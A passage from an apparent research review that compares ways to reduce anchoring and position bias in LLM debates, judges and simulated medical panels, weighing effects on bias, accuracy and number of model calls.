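With the labels, the five models favoured the other participant's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Removing the labels almost eliminated this bias in Qwen2.5-32B. But in Llama, it turned a 15-point lead for switching answers into a 16-point lead for keeping them, and on school maths it only cut gpt-oss-20b's gap from 19 points to 11. Choi and colleagues say that removing the labels eliminates the bias, which is too strong a claim for these cases.

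Hiding the labels mostly prevented harmful changes. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched from right answers to wrong ones 64% less often, but from wrong to right only 15% less often. Yet the groups' accuracy hardly changed on any benchmark. Choi and colleagues prove that in their model the expected belief in the right answer stays the same whatever the weights, so hiding the labels should not raise accuracy. The larger drop in harmful switches suggests that real copies might gain a little, but strong copies seldom disagree, and many individual changes don't alter the majority vote.

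Hiding the labels would do little for anchoring, as a similar calculation shows. Suppose one instance answers 100 and an anchored one answers 160, and each adopts the other's answer 80% of the time. Their expected answers are then 148 and 112, which average 130. If hiding the labels cuts the switching rate to 50%, both expected answers become 130, so the average doesn't change. This reduces deference to other participants, but the instances can still read the anchored answer of 160.

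Hiding identities could also hide expertise. Choi and colleagues checked this by assigning personas, such as a doctor and a general assistant, to copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Without labels, the other copies adopted each persona's answers a third less often. But the two personas were about equally accurate on their own, so the group had no real expert whose influence could be lost.

### An unbiased critic

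In *Judging with Many Minds*, judges became less consistent after debating an ordinary critic. The researchers then kept the same judges but replaced the critic with Qwen1.5-32B modified by a method called PINE. PINE changes how a model handles word positions and which words can influence which others, so that the order of the two texts under review no longer matters.

The table shows how often a verdict stayed the same when the two texts were swapped. The ordinary critic is another copy of the judge, and both debates ran for three rounds.

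| Judge | Questions | No debate | Ordinary critic | Unbiased critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 79.3% | 64.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Pairs with human preferences | 79.3% | 69.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MT-Bench | 81.4% | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Pairs with human preferences | 82.3% | 69.0% | 78.8% |

The unbiased critic outperformed the ordinary one by 9 to 18 percentage points. Compared with no debate, however, it gained less than one point on average, and Llama did worse on the second set of questions. So most of the benefit came from avoiding the harm that debate had done.

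Some of the benefit may also come from reduced noise. A critic that ignores order gives more consistent criticism when the texts swap places, and this alone would make the judge's verdicts match more often. The experiment also changed both the critic's model and its bias, and did not include an unmodified Qwen1.5-32B as a critic.

The same model helped much less when a meta-judge combined several independent verdicts. Adding it to a pool of four other judges raised position consistency in six of twelve comparisons and lowered it in the other six, and the average change was almost zero. When the meta-judge had to pick one verdict, it did not favor the unbiased one. An unbiased participant seems to need a direct exchange with the judge to have much influence.

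For anchoring, the nearest equivalent is an instance whose prompt leaves out the planted number. But a user who can tell that the number is irrelevant can leave it out of every prompt. Leaving it out of only one prompt makes more sense when the number might be informative and the user wants a second opinion that does not depend on it.

### What the chair's persona changes

Many groups have a chair that makes the final decision. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, tested how much the chair's instructions matter. They simulated a spine surgery department with seven roles, most of them played by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and gave it 20 published cases of spinal cord compression caused by wear in the neck. They kept the case reports and risk assessments the same in every run and changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy. They ran each version three times per case.

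| Chair | Chose to operate now | Cases where all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The autocratic and avoidant chairs were much more consistent across repeated runs than the chair without a persona, mainly because each made the same decision in nearly every case. The autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 56 of 60 runs. If it had chosen surgery at random at that rate, regardless of the case, all three runs of a case would still have agreed on surgery about (56/60)³ = 81% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was no higher for either chair than for the chair without a persona.

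"Bias" here means a shift away from the decisions of the chair without a persona, since nobody knows the right decision in each case. The shift was mostly in timing. Each chair planned eventual surgery in at least 88% of runs, but the avoidant chair usually ordered more tests first.

Consistent decisions can still overlook a problem, as one case shows. A 75-year-old man with difficulty walking had a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid on the brain. Without a persona, the chair chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and more tests in a third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation each time and never mentioned the fluid. His real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

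The consultative chair is closest to what a defender of debate would recommend. It had to ask at least two junior colleagues for their opinions and answer reasonable objections. The deputy, which had instructions to raise contested questions, made 6.2 objections per run instead of 3.4, but the share of immediate operations fell by only five percentage points (confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 12). More dissent did not detectably change the decisions, though 20 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

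A persona could lower an anchoring index in the same misleading way, by making the chair give one fixed answer whatever number it had read.

### Making the model state the anchor

The simplest remedy that does not involve discussion is to add a line to the prompt. Kraishan told seven models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, whereas longer reasoning had not reliably reduced it.

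The anchor had shifted answers by an average of 16.3% of the scale, and restating the numbers reduced that shift by only 1.5 percentage points, or about a tenth. With only five scenarios, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Five of the seven models became less anchored, but DeepSeek-V3 became more anchored.

Kraishan suggests that the instruction to repeat a number weakens the number's influence by redirecting the model's attention. But the experiment did not test a different instruction of similar length, so another small task before answering might have worked just as well.

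Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model was less anchored. This might suggest that restating the anchor would do harm, but a model may mention a number because it is already relying on it. The finding would then be little evidence of what happens when a prompt requires the model to mention the anchor, so the two results can both hold.

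In a debate, an instruction to restate the planted number could spread the bias, because an instance that restates it in a message shows it to every instance that had not seen it. Instances would therefore have to restate the number privately.

Huang and colleagues used the anchoring index to test other remedies for single models. Telling the model to think carefully lowered the index from 0.39 to 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 0.46 to 0.47 in Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations left it unchanged in both. The better version of DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions of the network's earlier and final layers, lowered it to 0.38 in Llama and 0.39 in Qwen. None of these remedies lowered the index as much as the prompt that made a model state its own standard before answering.

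### Hints from several directions

A planted number might also matter less if the prompt contains other relevant numbers. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* concluded this in 2024, using 62 questions from a prediction game. One question asked for Tesla's share price at 1 pm the following Tuesday. Every prompt gave the price from a week earlier, $334.34. Some prompts added that day's low of $326.00, and others added its high of $343.55.

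GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times. In 162 comparisons between the two hints, the answers went against the direction of the hints only 11 times. Telling the models to ignore the hints was not enough to stop the hints from influencing their answers. The paper instead recommends collecting hints from many angles, so that no single one dominates.

All the Tesla prices are evidence about next week's price, so giving the model more of them may improve its forecast as well as reduce anchoring. The remedy is also hard to score, because if every prompt contains both the high and the low number, there are no separate high-anchor and low-anchor groups and the anchoring index is meaningless. Researchers would have to compare the answers with those from prompts without hints, or add another number and measure how far it still moves the answers.

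Extra information does not always reduce anchoring. When Huang and colleagues gave models background knowledge that did not include the answer, Qwen's index fell from 0.46 to 0.42, but Llama's rose from 0.39 to 0.41. Llama was anchored on 62% of the irrelevant-number questions, up from 29%. The added text may have made its answers less stable, which would also raise that percentage.

A debate can also collect hints if its members have different information. A single prompt containing all the same facts would need only one call, but it is not always an adequate substitute. In the forecasting experiment by Li and colleagues, one instance of GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with all the documents than with none, while copies that were each given different documents improved after exchanging reasons.

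### Several estimates from one model

Jhang asked models for five estimates in a single answer, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated how likely it was that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for a single figure. When asked for five, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

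The idea comes from research on people, who can be more accurate when they average several of their own guesses. People in those experiments often guess at different times, but a model writes all five estimates in one response, so the first can influence the other four.

The effect on anchoring by random numbers depended on the model. In Qwen3-8B, the average logarithmic index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but in gpt-oss-120b it rose from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang did not formally test these changes. A formal test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 detected no difference.

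One possible explanation is that asking Qwen3-8B for five figures makes it harder for the model to simply repeat the anchor. The same request may lead a model that would otherwise give one firm answer to add doubtful alternatives, which the anchor can influence.

Asking for several estimates can also reduce accuracy. On probability problems with a calculable answer, it raised the average error by about 1.0 percentage point in Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 points in Qwen3-8B. A later experiment tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights raised two measures of error and one of framing bias by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed these measures by less than 0.1 points, so the problem came from what the prompt asked for rather than from the averaging.

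In the small pilot with GPT-4o-mini, Jhang also replaced the 0–100 answer scale with one from 0 to 13. The gap between five-estimate answers after high and low numbers fell from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points. A planted percentage may be harder to copy onto an unfamiliar scale, but the pilot was too small to rule out chance.

### Anchoring, accuracy and cost compared

| Method | Effect on anchoring | Effect on accuracy | Model calls |
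|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, three copies and two rounds of discussion | Not measured | Little or no gain over a vote in most tests | 9 |
| Debate without labels | Not measured | Almost none compared with ordinary debate | Same as ordinary debate |
| Judge with an unbiased critic, three rounds | Not measured | Not measured, only consistency | 7 |
| Stating a standard first | Index fell by 0.09 in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen | Not measured | 1 or 2 |
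| Restating the numbers | Shift fell from 16.3% to 14.8% of the scale | Not measured | 1 |
| Five weighted estimates | Index fell by 0.61 in Qwen3-8B and rose by 0.16 in gpt-oss-120b | Worse on several probability tasks | 1 |

The effects on anchoring are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different models, questions and measures. Collecting hints from several directions is not included because it cannot be scored with the index. That method takes one call to answer, plus the work of finding the hints.

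Longer debates use more tokens and seem to add little accuracy. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate between Qwen instances raised accuracy from 88.0% for the opening vote to 89.2%. Between the sixth and eleventh turns, accuracy changed by only half a point while the instances wrote about eight million tokens. When the opening majority was wrong, discussion left the Qwen groups unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% when the instances reconsidered without communicating.

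Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, studied confirmation bias, which here means a model's tendency to favour an answer that the prompt implies. Their method imitates a debate within a single model by adjusting a concept inside it to several strengths and combining the results. In a direct comparison, it matched or beat multi-agent debate with a fraction of the computation. However, it needs access to the model's internal values, which most users of commercial models do not have.

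No study appears to have compared debate with restating the numbers, stating a standard or asking for several estimates, using the same questions and anchors. To beat the prompt that asks for a standard, a debate between three copies of Llama-3.1-8B that all read the anchor would have to lower the index from 0.39 to below 0.31 without making the answers less accurate. That prompt needs at most two calls, compared with nine for the debate.
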